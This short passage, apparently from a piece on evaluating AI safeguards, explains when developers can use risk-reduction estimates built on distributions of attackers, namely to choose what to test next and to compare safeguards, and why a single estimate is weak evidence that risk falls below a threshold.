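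A developer can reasonably use estimates of risk reduction based on attacker distributions to decide what to test next, or to choose between two safeguards when one reduces risk more under every prior she considers plausible. She shouldn't use a single estimate to show that risk is below a threshold, particularly if a few more successes by skilled attackers would push the estimate above it.
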